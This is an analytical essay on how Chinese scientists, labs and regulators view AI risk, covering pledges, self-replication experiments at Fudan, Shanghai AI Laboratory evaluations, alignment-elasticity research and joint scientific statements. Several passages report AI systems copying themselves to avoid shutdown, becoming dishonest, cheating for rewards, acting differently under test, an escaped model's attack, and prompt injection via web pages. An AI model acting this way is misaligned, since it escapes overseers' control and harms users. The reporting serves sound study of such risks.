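CAICT also follows up on the industry pledge of December 2024, which China Media Project read as putting political security first. The 17 signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei. Concordia AI reports that the companies agreed to fund safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, allow outside oversight and support research on the safety of advanced AI. Most of these measures would help against several hazards at once. For example, a team that attacks its own model may be looking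 for forbidden political answers, instructions for a weapon or signs of deception.

The pledge is voluntary, but CAICT asked the companies to report by the following March on how they had organised their safety teams and which data they used for tests. It encouraged them to share their methods of judging risk and referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety policies, so its model for good practice was partly American.

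In AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Elmgren reports that companies renewed the commitments in July 2025 under CnAISDA's name, with slightly more emphasis on preventing risks from the most advanced AI. DeepSeek did not take part. Three Chinese companies had also signed international commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, but none had fulfilled them. Compliance was patchy elsewhere too, but the failure still makes the promises poor evidence of concern about AI risk.

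### Do they mean it?

Sceptics have two other explanations for Chinese safety talk. The first is diplomacy. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, argues in the DigiChina forum that Chinese leaders have more reason to show that they share foreign concerns now that Chinese models are close to the best American ones. Foreign customers and governments may otherwise distrust the models. She leaves open whether the change is "strategic or opportunistic".

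The second explanation is party control. People close to the regulators told Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society, who attended the 2026 conference, that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. He found that Chinese AI laboratories treat safety as a matter of obeying rules, and that losing control of AI is largely absent from their priorities. Several of his contacts argued that American limits on chip sales leave them too little computing power for safety tests. This may be true, but a laboratory that wanted more chips would also have reason to say it.

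Paul Triolo, writing alongside Graylin in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, called Xi's reference to safety groundbreaking and thought the debate had moved well beyond public order. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Graylin was describing regulators and commercial developers and Triolo was mostly describing research institutes. Graylin also noticed that some of these institutes were paying more attention to loss of control.

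Elmgren answers the sceptics in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. Most of the statements he collected from Huang Tiejun, Zhang Bo and Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Laboratory, were in Chinese. Many came from speeches to entirely Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them in English. He says this would be an incredibly incompetent way to fool foreigners.

This is a good reply to the claim that the scientists were performing for foreigners. It does not answer the claim about party control, because a domestic audience is the one the Party would want to influence. It also leaves other motives open. Elmgren thinks some experts may want to be seen as members of a global class of far-sighted thinkers, especially if they took up the subject recently and have little of substance to say about it. His argument is also about scientists rather than the state. The CnAISDA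 study, which he co-wrote, attributes the state's support mainly to a wish for participation. The two judgements are compatible because a government can sponsor sincere people for reasons of its own.

If diplomacy explained the state's own statements, officials should sound more worried abroad than at home. Some evidence fits this, since CnAISDA is directed at an international audience and the government's main annual report to China's legislature in March 2025 did not address AI safety. But the Third Plenum decision and the emergency plan are domestic planning documents, and Lu notes that Xi gave AI safety substantial attention at a national science conference a few days before he spoke in Shanghai. CAICT's ranking is also an odd thing to publish if the aim was to convince foreigners that China takes loss of control seriously.

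Party control explains the binding rules and most of the tests well, but it explains less well why a standards committee would warn about machines that copy themselves, because censorship doesn't require such a warning. A government that values control may also fear a machine that nobody controls. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, cites scientists' warnings about superintelligence in proposing that the central government should have the power to suspend the most dangerous AI work. According to Concordia AI, he also says that regulation would help China shape global rules. His essay combines worry about catastrophe with a wish for state power and diplomatic influence, and probably no one of these is the sole real motive.

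More quotations would not settle the dispute. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, collects encouraging statements, as its title suggests, so it cannot show how typical they are. Actions that involve some sacrifice would be better evidence. For example, the state could require developers to test for loss of control, or delay a profitable model that failed. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects stricter testing before release to follow Xi's speech. Such testing would support the case for sincerity only if it covered more than forbidden content and help with crime.

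### What people cannot say

Political limits on speech make Chinese experts' public statements harder to interpret. Elmgren says in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* that prudent experts generally avoid stating beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines, and that some prominent people may repeat messages officials have told them to promote. Experts have more freedom to speak where the leadership has not settled on a position.

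These limits can lead experts to understate their worry, as well as to exaggerate it to please a government that talks about safety. According to Sheehan, scholars debating AI policy often use a Party saying, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." A scientist who privately wanted all work on superintelligence to stop would contradict it by saying so, and might ask for more safety research instead. Nobody in China could easily warn that the Party might misuse a superintelligence. Chinese editors removed or disguised such a warning even when its author was an American, Dario Amodei.

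Huang's record shows how hard it is to tell the reasons for a public position. Two years after signing the open letter for a pause, he said in an interview that the right response to a sharp spear is to build a stronger shield, not to blunt the spear. He may have come to prefer faster work on defences, or he may have adjusted to a government that wanted faster development. Elmgren finds no sign that he had changed his mind about the pause.

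The limits also change with time. When Gao and Huang put their names to a prediction of catastrophe in June 2021, China's top leaders had not yet endorsed the idea that AI must stay under human control, so the two men could expect no obvious political reward. A scientist who warns of loss of control after July 2026 can quote Xi and may find it easier to get research funding, while one who thinks the idea is nonsense now has a reason to keep quiet. Recent statements in favour of human control are therefore likely to overstate agreement, while the rarity of calls to slow down probably understates it. Nobody has measured either of these opposing biases, so there is no simple way to correct for them when judging Chinese opinion as a whole.

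### Talks with Washington

In September 2026 the Chinese and American governments began to discuss AI risk more formally. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" between negotiators who were meeting about trade. A few days later Xi and President Trump met at the White House. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

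The dialogue's name suggests more agreement with Bostrom than either government has expressed. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) explains that "superintelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, so the name does not show that Xi or Trump expects superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

The agenda is more informative. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said that the next meeting between Trump and Xi, planned for the following week in Shenzhen, would take the dialogue further. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. These topics come close to the concern about losing control of AI, though this is an American official's description of what China had agreed to discuss. Bessent also wanted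 to prevent misunderstandings, and the alert channel could help with that even if neither government believed in runaway superintelligence, as long as each feared that the other might mistake an accident for an attack.

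## Have Chinese laboratories found evidence of their own?

In December 2024, four computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two AI models could already copy themselves without human help (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). They took the question from OpenAI and Google, which had tested their own, more capable models for this ability and reported the lowest level of risk.

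Someone who knew only the companies' results would have expected the Fudan models to fail, so by Barnett's test their success was new information, even though the researchers had borrowed the question. But two laboratories that use the same faulty test can make the same mistake, and researchers who look for a danger may be keener to publish a frightening result than a dull one.

### Machines that copy themselves

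Pan and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each with about 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They gave each model software for planning and typing commands, told it to replicate itself, and then left it alone. They counted a trial as a success only if the model produced a second copy that ran separately and could do everything the first could. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine, and neither ever refused.

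In three trials Llama never worked out what copying itself would involve. In another failed trial the system switched off its own model because it suspected a technical conflict, which would be unexpected if it were trying to survive.

A few months later, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 32 systems, again with ten trials each. Eleven copied themselves at least once, though a later passage in the paper gives the number as nine. The best system succeeded in seven of its ten trials. A model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer, succeeded in three. Systems that scored higher on a general test of ability also tended to copy themselves more often (a correlation of 0.69, where 1 is perfect).

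The idea that self-replication is a danger sign came from abroad. Pan and colleagues cite the Asilomar principles of 2017, which Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk endorsed, and the risk frameworks of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. They also say they followed the companies' method, but their own comparison of the tests shows some large differences.

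| Tester | What the system had to install | Where |
|---|---|---|
| METR | GPT-J, an older open model | Amazon's cloud service |
| Google DeepMind | Mistral-7B, a small open model | Google's cloud service |
| OpenAI | Mistral-7B | A container (a sealed-off part of a computer) |
| Fudan | A complete copy of itself | A container on the researchers' own machine |

The Fudan task was harder in one way, because the system had to reproduce all of itself, but easier in others. The instructions included the password for the target machine, and the model's files were in a folder it could read, whereas a company keeps a commercial model's files on its own servers. Nobody tried to stop the copying, though a time limit of up to two hours simulated the point when a supervisor might notice.

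Pan and colleagues suspect that the companies failed to elicit their models' full abilities. They complain that nobody can check this because the companies published too little about their set-ups. The Fudan team describes its own set-up in full. The complaint is fair, but it does not show whether the Fudan team elicited more of its models' abilities or gave them an easier task.

The words "red line" in the first paper's title also overstate the result. Pan and colleagues quote a statement by Yoshua Bengio and others that no AI system should be able to copy itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". In the main trials the researchers gave no assistance, but they had told the systems to copy themselves, so the systems had approval. The systems showed an ability that a disobedient machine would need, but they did not disobey.

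In the second paper, Pan and colleagues try to close this gap. They told a Qwen system that an upgrade would permanently shut down its old version, and asked it to keep the system running and preserve its ongoing work. The system copied itself to a new server, which they call spontaneous. But copying is an obvious way to keep something running, so the system may have been following instructions. They describe one such trial and give no success rate. The experiments are therefore good evidence of what small open models could do by early 2025, but weak evidence of what they would do unasked.

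### A calmer verdict from Shanghai

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed institute in the same city, gave a less alarming account. According to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, the laboratory's main aims are to support the Chinese AI industry and make technical breakthroughs. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorted models into green, yellow and red zones for seven kinds of risk, and none reached red. For self-replication, most models were green and only certain reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were yellow.

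The two papers use "red line" differently. For the Fudan team, a system crossed the line if it could copy itself. The laboratory also considered where the system would run and where a threat would come from. An institute with a duty to help industry may also prefer a calm finding, and a team that has discovered a danger may prefer a dramatic one. Still, the two teams were evidently not repeating a single official message.

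The laboratory's February update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), covers eight Chinese and five American models. (This Liu is not the Liu of the 2021 paper on strong AI.) The notion of "frontier" risk comes from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR, and some of the hacking exercises come from an existing benchmark, CyBench. The laboratory added 17 more complex hacking scenarios to another benchmark, PACEbench. It also added new experiments on deception and on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

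Some results were reassuring. Models solved hacking exercises of low and medium difficulty but consistently failed those that needed long planning. But the laboratory stopped testing on 31 January 2026, and by July the attack on Hugging Face had made that limit look much less certain.

When flawed examples made up only 1% to 5% of the training data, models became dishonest on other subjects as well. Some agents that built up their own memories and tools developed unsafe behavior, and reminding them about safety gave only superficial protection. Liu, Yu and colleagues also found that newer reasoning models were much better at persuasion than earlier ones. They then trained models to resist persuasion, which reduced the shifts in their opinions by up to 62%.

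Each of these findings could have come out differently, so they count as new evidence even where the category came from abroad. They support the claim that developers have trouble making models behave reliably, but none of them shows a model pursuing power over a long period. The report also needs careful reading, because its text names Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral among the model families it covers, but its list of tested models includes none from these families.

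Other Chinese groups also test AI for risks. Yi Zeng is the last author of another risk evaluation from the same month, *ForesightSafety Bench* by Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark that February. CAICT's first results of the year covered only agents that run on people's own devices, so its testing for loss of control was still only planned.

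### Training that wears off

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an older experiment at Peking University on why alignment training is easy to undo. Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In pre-training it learns to predict text from an enormous collection, and in alignment training it learns from a much smaller set of examples to be helpful and avoid harm. Researchers already knew that a little more training could undo the second stage.

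Their answer is that the larger set of data has a stronger hold. They treat a model as a program for compressing data, because predicting text well and compressing it well amount to the same task. They then work out what happens when a small amount of new training disturbs the model. Under certain assumptions, its performance on each earlier set of data worsens in inverse proportion to the size of that set:

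loss on alignment data ÷ loss on pre-training data ≈ size of pre-training data ÷ size of alignment data

If the pre-training set is 1,000 times as large, the model loses its alignment roughly 1,000 times as fast, leaving aside a constant factor. Ji and colleagues call this elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches further under the same pull.

To test the idea, they trained three Llama models in stages and saved a version after each stage. They then trained earlier versions to imitate later ones, and later versions to imitate earlier ones, and compared the errors. The error was smaller when a later version imitated an earlier one in all 27 comparisons, though some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different texts, so part of the difference may have arisen only because the earlier versions wrote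 more predictable sentences.

In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models to write favourable film reviews and then trained them on a small number of unfavourable ones. The models trained on the largest number of favourable reviews started with the best scores, but their scores fell fastest before the decline slowed. The same pattern appeared when the researchers used safe and unsafe conversations instead of reviews. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pre-training.

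If that trend continues, alignment will be least durable in the most capable systems. But the largest model in the size comparison had 7 billion parameters, and the Shanghai laboratory has since tested one with 1 trillion. Ji and colleagues leave measuring how elasticity changes with size to later work. They also acknowledge that their assumption about how the data are distributed needs checking.

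The word "resist" in the title need not imply that a model wants anything, since a spring also resists. The experiments don't show a model defending its goals in the way Bostrom expects. They bear on the earlier problem of getting the right goals into a machine and keeping them there. The later Shanghai result on flawed training data also suggests that a small amount of training can have a disproportionately large effect on a model's behaviour.

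The study used mostly foreign materials. Its main models came from Meta and Google, and two of the three datasets in the first experiment came from outside the group. The group had created the third, a collection of safe and unsafe answers called BeaverTails. It also developed the explanation and made the measurements itself, which makes this the clearest example among the Chinese studies of work that goes beyond repeating a Western test.

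### A running record of risk

Because single studies of AI models go out of date quickly, Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation, runs a platform that tests new models as they appear and tracks the results. According to *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of the American podcast The Cognitive Revolution based on a visit in July 2026, it covers 47 models and five kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of control. The platform compares each model's capability score with its safety score, because highly capable models with weak safeguards are the most worrying.

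*10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, which covers an earlier round of results, reported that the highest recorded risk had risen over one year by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks. This measure can never fall, and one high-risk model could raise it while all the others became safer. The GPT and Claude models stayed at low risk throughout. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated.

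Version 2.0 of the platform followed on 19 July 2026. In August Concordia announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The severalfold rise is not directly comparable with the earlier rise of 50%, because a new version can bring new tests or a new scale.

Concordia's ranking of companies has some outside support. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, a Western safety organisation, measures how easily people can bypass models' safeguards. The Cognitive Revolution reports that he and Concordia put the developers in the same order, with OpenAI and Anthropic safest, Google and xAI behind them and Chinese developers last. A Chinese organisation that wanted to flatter its own country would be unlikely to publish that order. However, Concordia exists to reduce catastrophic risk, so it has more reason to highlight a rising danger than a falling one.

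Concordia has also begun to work with a developer it ranks, Z.AI, the Chinese maker of the GLM models. In November 2026 three Z.AI employees and five people from Concordia produced the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Anybody can download and run open-weight models, like those in the Fudan tests.

### Zhou Bowen's 45-degree law

At the World AI Conference in 2024, Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, introduced the best-known Chinese proposal for using such measurements. It plots a system's ability on the horizontal axis of a graph and its safety on the vertical axis. Progress should follow the 45-degree line, so that both rise together. A system below the line has gained ability faster than safety.

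Researchers from the laboratory and Tsinghua University developed the idea in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024). They set out five levels of trustworthiness for AGI: perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. They also sort existing research into a "causal ladder" modelled on that of Judea Pearl, an American computer scientist who distinguished noticing patterns, predicting the effects of actions and imagining what would have happened otherwise.

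The closest Western equivalent of the 45-degree law is the policy of matching safeguards to ability. Anthropic, for example, used to make firm commitments about what it would do if its models reached certain levels, but according to The Cognitive Revolution it has since dropped them. Zhou's line sets no such levels and doesn't require developers to stop. Its aim is balance, which suits a country whose leaders want rapid development and safety at once. Bostrom thinks people must solve the control problem before anyone builds a superintelligence, whereas a developer following Zhou's line could keep advancing as long as safety kept up.

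The law compares ability and safety, which have no common measure, so the angle of the line depends on the scales chosen for the axes. Doubling the scale for safety would tilt every model's path without making any model safer. The law is therefore useful as a reminder that safety should keep pace with ability, but a regulator could not apply it without first agreeing on tests and scales, some of which platforms like Concordia's supply. The podcast's host, who finds the idea useful, says that Chinese models are visibly below the line and that people in the Chinese field hardly dispute this.

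Zhou's later work has a more direct Western source. "R²AI", a 2025 paper with Zhou as last author, opens by citing "Guaranteed Safe AI", a research programme led by David Dalrymple. In March 2026 Zhou became chair of a new AI safety group at TC260, the national standards committee. According to Concordia AI, he used the group's first meeting to call for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to consider recognising one another's test results.

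### Fifty papers a month

These studies belong to a fast-growing literature. Concordia published the latest edition of its *State of AI Safety in China* report in July 2026, with a database of Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI. By mid-2026, 50 to 60 such papers were appearing each month, according to The Cognitive Revolution. Its host estimated that English-speaking countries produce 50 to a few hundred a month, and concluded that the gap is no longer enormous. His estimate is too broad to support much more than that.

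He says the Chinese total has risen more than tenfold from "a couple" a month in 2023. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) gives a higher starting point of six a month for the seven months to about October 2023, and nearly 15 a month for the next six months. From that starting point, the rise to 2026 was eight- to tenfold.

According to the 2024 edition, Concordia counted only papers that had a substantial contribution from Chinese authors and studied large general-purpose models or AI for scientific research. This leaves out safety research on smaller systems, including some of the work on the neural network fragility that worried Zhang Bo. It also makes rapid growth in the count more likely, because a team that moved the same research from a small model to a large one would be counted for the first time.

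Concordia adapted its categories from those of the American researcher Dan Hendrycks. The categories include alignment, resistance to attack, interpretation of models' inner workings, and wider problems such as cyberattacks and deepfakes. Alignment was the most common subject in 2024 and interpretation was rare, though according to the podcast, interest in it has grown. Many of the papers have little to do with catastrophe. For example, a paper on a better way to label AI-generated text counts as safety research whether or not its authors worry about superintelligence.

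The label "Chinese" is also applied loosely. Concordia identified 11 leading groups in 2024, counting a group if one of its senior researchers had guided at least three of the papers. One was at Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia. Another was a team at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, but its safety researchers worked in the United States. The total is therefore a poor guide to how much of the research is independent of the West, though it is a fair measure of how much Chinese teams do.

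Many of the papers have close Western counterparts. Chinese teams have studied whether models behave differently when they notice a test, as Anthropic has, and have built tests for deception that resemble those of the British organisation Apollo Research. There are also local additions, including a Shanghai AI Laboratory benchmark called FLAMES, which checks for values such as harmony alongside the usual standards of harmlessness. But the podcast's host asked Chinese researchers about building alignment on Confucian ideas and found nobody doing it. One professor told him that they were all engineers and none had studied philosophy.

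The host thinks he saw one case of parallel discovery. At an event connected with the 2026 World AI Conference, a speaker described a way to confine dangerous knowledge to separate parts of a model, which its owners could then switch off. The American company AE Studio and Anthropic had published a very similar method that month. The host says that the idea arrived independently, but an earlier version of the American work had been public since October 2024, and he himself describes a large Chinese company that uses an AI agent to read American safety discussions every day. No paper on the Chinese method was available, so there was no list of references to check. (Anthropic also sponsored the episode.)

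### The same events, seen from everywhere

Researchers can also agree because they have seen the same thing happen. When an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, people in Beijing and Berkeley received the same news. This differs from reading the same book, because everyone who borrows an argument from *Superintelligence* also inherits any flaw in it, whereas the attack was a real event that might not have happened.

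The attack was still only one event. Suppose such an attack is three times as likely if advanced AI is hard to control as if it is easy. Anyone who hears of it should then triple the odds that control is hard. If scientists in three countries all do so, a reader who consults all of them should still triple the odds only once, not multiply them by 27. The scientists may interpret the attack differently, and a Chinese researcher who examined its records and found an innocent explanation would add an independent assessment. But most people abroad have had to rely on what the organisations involved chose to publish.

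Chinese researchers had more direct experience of OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model carry out tasks on a user's computer. It spread rapidly in China in early 2026. The industry ministry issued a warning through its database of software weaknesses on 5 February. In March, the national cybersecurity emergency team also warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make the program leak data, and that it could misinterpret what users wanted. The Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", and the topic drew over a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu.

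Research followed quickly. Concordia AI mentions a security framework from Tsinghua University and the financial technology company Ant Group, and a tool from the Beijing AI Safety Institute for checking installations. CAICT and two universities found a weakness in the program and supplied a fix. TC260 later published a 90-page study of the risks from agents, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. These teams were responding to software in use around them, much as Zhang Bo had responded to unreliable neural networks. But most of what they found was ordinary security flaws, and a program that leaks its owner's data is very different from one that nobody can shut down.

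One Chinese test had a reassuring result. Shanghai AI Laboratory followed OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to see whether they would pick up bad behaviour from one another. Liu, Yu and colleagues tentatively concluded that taking part may not make the agents less safe. This result makes it harder to argue that Chinese laboratories publish only findings that support the warnings.

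The official response to the July attack is less clear. In September Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged the risk of loss of control, and that TC260 had issued a third version of its safety framework. In October Concordia reported on DeepSeek's efforts to stop agents from earning rewards by cheating on their tasks. All of this came after the attack, but the timing alone does not show a connection. Chinese institutions were already paying attention to loss of control. Xi had spoken of it at the Politburo in January, and CAICT had added it to its benchmark in February.

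## How closely are concerned Chinese experts tied to Western colleagues?

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) reported more than 370 signatories. The three from China were Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two scientists at Tsinghua University, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan Xianyuan. Zeng and Zhang signed another joint warning that October, and most later statements by Chinese and Western scientists carry at least one of their names.

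### Fifty-three signatures, 26 people

Eight texts account for most of the joint warnings. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark co-founded, published an open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments. The extinction statement followed in May, and "Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress" appeared in the journal *Science* in 2024. The other five are statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, small meetings where Chinese and Western scientists talk for a few days. The meetings were held near Oxford (2023), in Beijing and Venice (2024), Shanghai (2025) and London (2026).

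These eight texts have at least 53 signatures from people at Chinese universities, institutes and companies, but those signatures come from only 26 people.

| Signatory | Pause letter | Extinction statement | *Science* paper | Dialogues (of five) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | | | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | | 1 | | 5 | 6 |
| Yi Zeng | 1 | 1 | | 3 | 5 |
| Xue Lan | | | 1 | 3 | 4 |
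| Fu Ying | | | | 3 | 3 |
| Zhang HongJiang | | | | 3 | 3 |
| Huang Tiejun | 1 | | | 1 | 2 |
| 19 others | | 1 | | 23 | 24 |
| **Total** | **2** | **3** | **2** | **46** | **53** |

These figures are minimums because they include only confirmed signatures. A blank does not mean that someone declined to sign. Most of the names come from two lists: *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, on the website of the Western safety organisation FAR.AI, and IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The lists differ on whether Zhang Ya-Qin signed in Venice. The figures include him because he helped convene the meeting.

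Seven people supplied 29 of the 53 signatures, so someone who reads five times in four years that "leading Chinese scientists" have issued a warning may be hearing mostly from Yao and Zhang. A repeated signature does not add another concerned expert, but it still has some value. Yao could have stopped signing if newer AI systems had reassured him, so his latest signature shows that he has not changed his mind.

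Some of the 26 are also close colleagues. Eight have posts at Tsinghua, and two of these, He Tianxing and Xu Wei, work at both research institutes that Yao heads. They may have reached their views on their own, but an assistant professor like He might find it awkward to refuse to sign a statement that his dean helped organise.

However, the number of signatories from Chinese institutions grew from four at the first dialogue to 15 at the fourth. New signatories at the fourth included a co-founder of the AI company Stepfun and a political scientist from Fudan University.

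### Who wrote the words

A signature is weaker evidence of a person's own views if they could not change the text. The extinction statement gives no date, probability or mechanism, so people with very different reasons could accept it. The organisers confirmed each name by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. This shows that the signatures are genuine but gives little evidence of what each signatory thought.

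The *Science* paper is more detailed. It warns of large-scale misuse and of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Yoshua Bengio is its first author, but Yao and Xue could presumably have asked for changes as co-authors, so their names on it are better evidence that they accept its reasoning.

Participants in the dialogues produce the statement themselves. Yao and Zhang convened the first dialogue with Bengio and Stuart Russell, so half of the conveners were Chinese, but the staff and money came mostly from the West. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) reports that FAR.AI organised the meeting with Russell's research centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation, which hosted it at its English country house. The Safe AI Forum, which began as a project of FAR.AI, now runs the series and takes no money from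 corporate AI laboratories. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants from this American charity of $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. The Berggruen Institute, which also ran the project on AI and Chinese philosophy, co-hosted the Venice meeting. Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory were partners for the Shanghai meeting.

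Chinese and Western experts who sign joint statements do not simply adopt one another's opinions, but the statements leave out their disagreements and so make them seem to agree more than they do. Fu Ying, the former vice minister, signed statements with Bengio in Beijing and Venice. In February 2025 she published an article disputing his warning that it is dangerous to release powerful models for anyone to download. As Singer and colleagues recount, she granted that such models may be easier to misuse but argued that openness also makes faults easier to find. Her view suits Chinese industry, which produces many of the leading open models. That July, she and Bengio both signed the Shanghai statement.

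Signing a statement is also weak evidence of a person's priorities. In Shanghai the participants declared that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Wei Kai and Hu Naying of the think tank CAICT were among the signatories. Four months later, CAICT gave loss of control its "medium-low" ranking. The two positions are compatible, since a system might try to evade control but be too weak to do much harm. But someone who knew only that Wei and Hu had signed would probably have guessed a higher ranking.

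The statements and Chinese laboratory research are also connected. In March 2024, participants in the Beijing dialogue called for a ban on developing AI that can copy itself without human help. Pan Xudong's team at Fudan published its first self-copying experiments that December, and he signed the Shanghai statement in July 2025. The experiments are still evidence because they could have failed, but they and Pan's signature are not independent sources.

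The subject of the dialogues has shifted as well. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text of the London declaration, which deals almost entirely with people using AI to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The declaration mentions loss of control only as one of the broader risks ahead. Yao and Zhang have signed all five statements, but the statements do not all make the same claim.

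The London declaration also forecasts that, within a year, people with very limited means and no government support will gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states. It should be possible to judge by April 2027 whether the signatories were right, which makes this forecast unusually testable compared with claims about extinction.

After the meetings in Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists also presented their statements to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The organisers say the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, FAR.AI's report on Venice, quotes a claim that many governments, including China's, have used the statements when writing policy. The organisers have an interest in saying so, but if it is true, some later official warnings in China may repeat what these scientists wrote.

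### Careers and go-betweens

Some signatories had foreign colleagues long before the dialogues began. Yao spent three decades at American universities. Xue is dean of Tsinghua's Schwarzman Scholars programme, where about 80% of students come from outside China. Three leaders of the Beijing Academy of AI have signed statements at the dialogues, and Tegmark spoke at the academy's 2024 conference.

Concordia AI is the clearest case of an organisation that connects Chinese and Western experts. Its founder, Brian Tse, describes his career in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. He started at Tsinghua and a deep-learning hardware company, at about the time AlphaGo was beating human Go champions. He found AlphaGo exciting but became more interested in how society should govern such machines. He went to Britain to join the Centre for the Governance of AI, which was founded at the University of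 Oxford, and presented his work at Google DeepMind. Around 2019 he advised OpenAI on how to release early language models such as GPT-2. He then returned to Beijing, helped the Beijing Academy of AI write ethical principles, and founded Concordia.

Bostrom also worked at Oxford, but that doesn't show that Tse took the argument from him. Tse says he was interested in governing AI before he went to Britain, though that doesn't mean he already feared a catastrophe. His colleague Kwan Yee Ng has a similarly mixed background, with degrees from the London School of Economics and Peking University. While she was senior programme manager at Concordia AI, she helped write the international report on AI safety that Bengio chairs.

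Concordia now takes part in the committees that write China's national standards and holds safety forums for Chinese and foreign experts. It can therefore bring ideas from Western laboratories into Chinese standards, or explain Chinese standards to the West. Tse and FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, both signed the Shanghai statement. The Cognitive Revolution reported that Concordia and FAR.AI ranked AI developers' safety in the same order. They may well have used separate tests, but the two organisations have ties.

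The people who write in English about Chinese concern over AI risk also form a small circle. Duff credits the idea for his survey of Chinese media to his supervisor, Oliver Guest, and thanks Karson Elmgren for comments. Guest, Elmgren and Scott Singer wrote the study of China's AI safety association, and thanked Matt Sheehan for his comments. Specialists normally help one another, and each study has its own evidence. But if they all conclude that some Chinese experts are sincerely worried, their agreement counts for less than agreement among researchers who had never read one another's drafts.

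### Did contact or concern come first?

Singer and colleagues give two different accounts of how concern about AI risk developed in China. In one passage, they present the Chinese association as an example of foreign ideas spreading into a different political system. Elsewhere, they trace the concern to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s and describe ideas that developed within China becoming part of an international movement.

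Both explanations can be right because they cover different things. The first fits institutions and policies. China's association was a response to the British and American institutes, and Chinese companies' safety pledge came after an international one signed in Seoul. The second is about the worry itself, which some Chinese scientists had expressed before any of these institutions existed. But a worry that developed in China could still have foreign sources. Gao and Huang, for example, published their 2021 paper in China and took much of its argument from Bostrom.

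Chinese scientists may have become worried through contact with Western colleagues, or they may have sought out those colleagues because they were already worried. The first dialogue gives some support to the second explanation, since at least three of its four signatories from Chinese institutions had already spoken out. Yao had raised AI safety in talks since about 2020. Zeng and Zhang had both signed the extinction statement, and Zeng had also signed the pause letter. In July 2023, three months before the dialogue, Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction. MIRI records that he added that people had given superintelligence no practical reason to protect them.

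So the dialogues cannot have caused the concern of these three, but earlier contact could have. Both texts that Zeng signed that spring came from outside China. TechNode notes that in 2020 he co-wrote an article on overcoming barriers to cross-cultural cooperation in AI ethics, so he was already thinking about working with foreigners.

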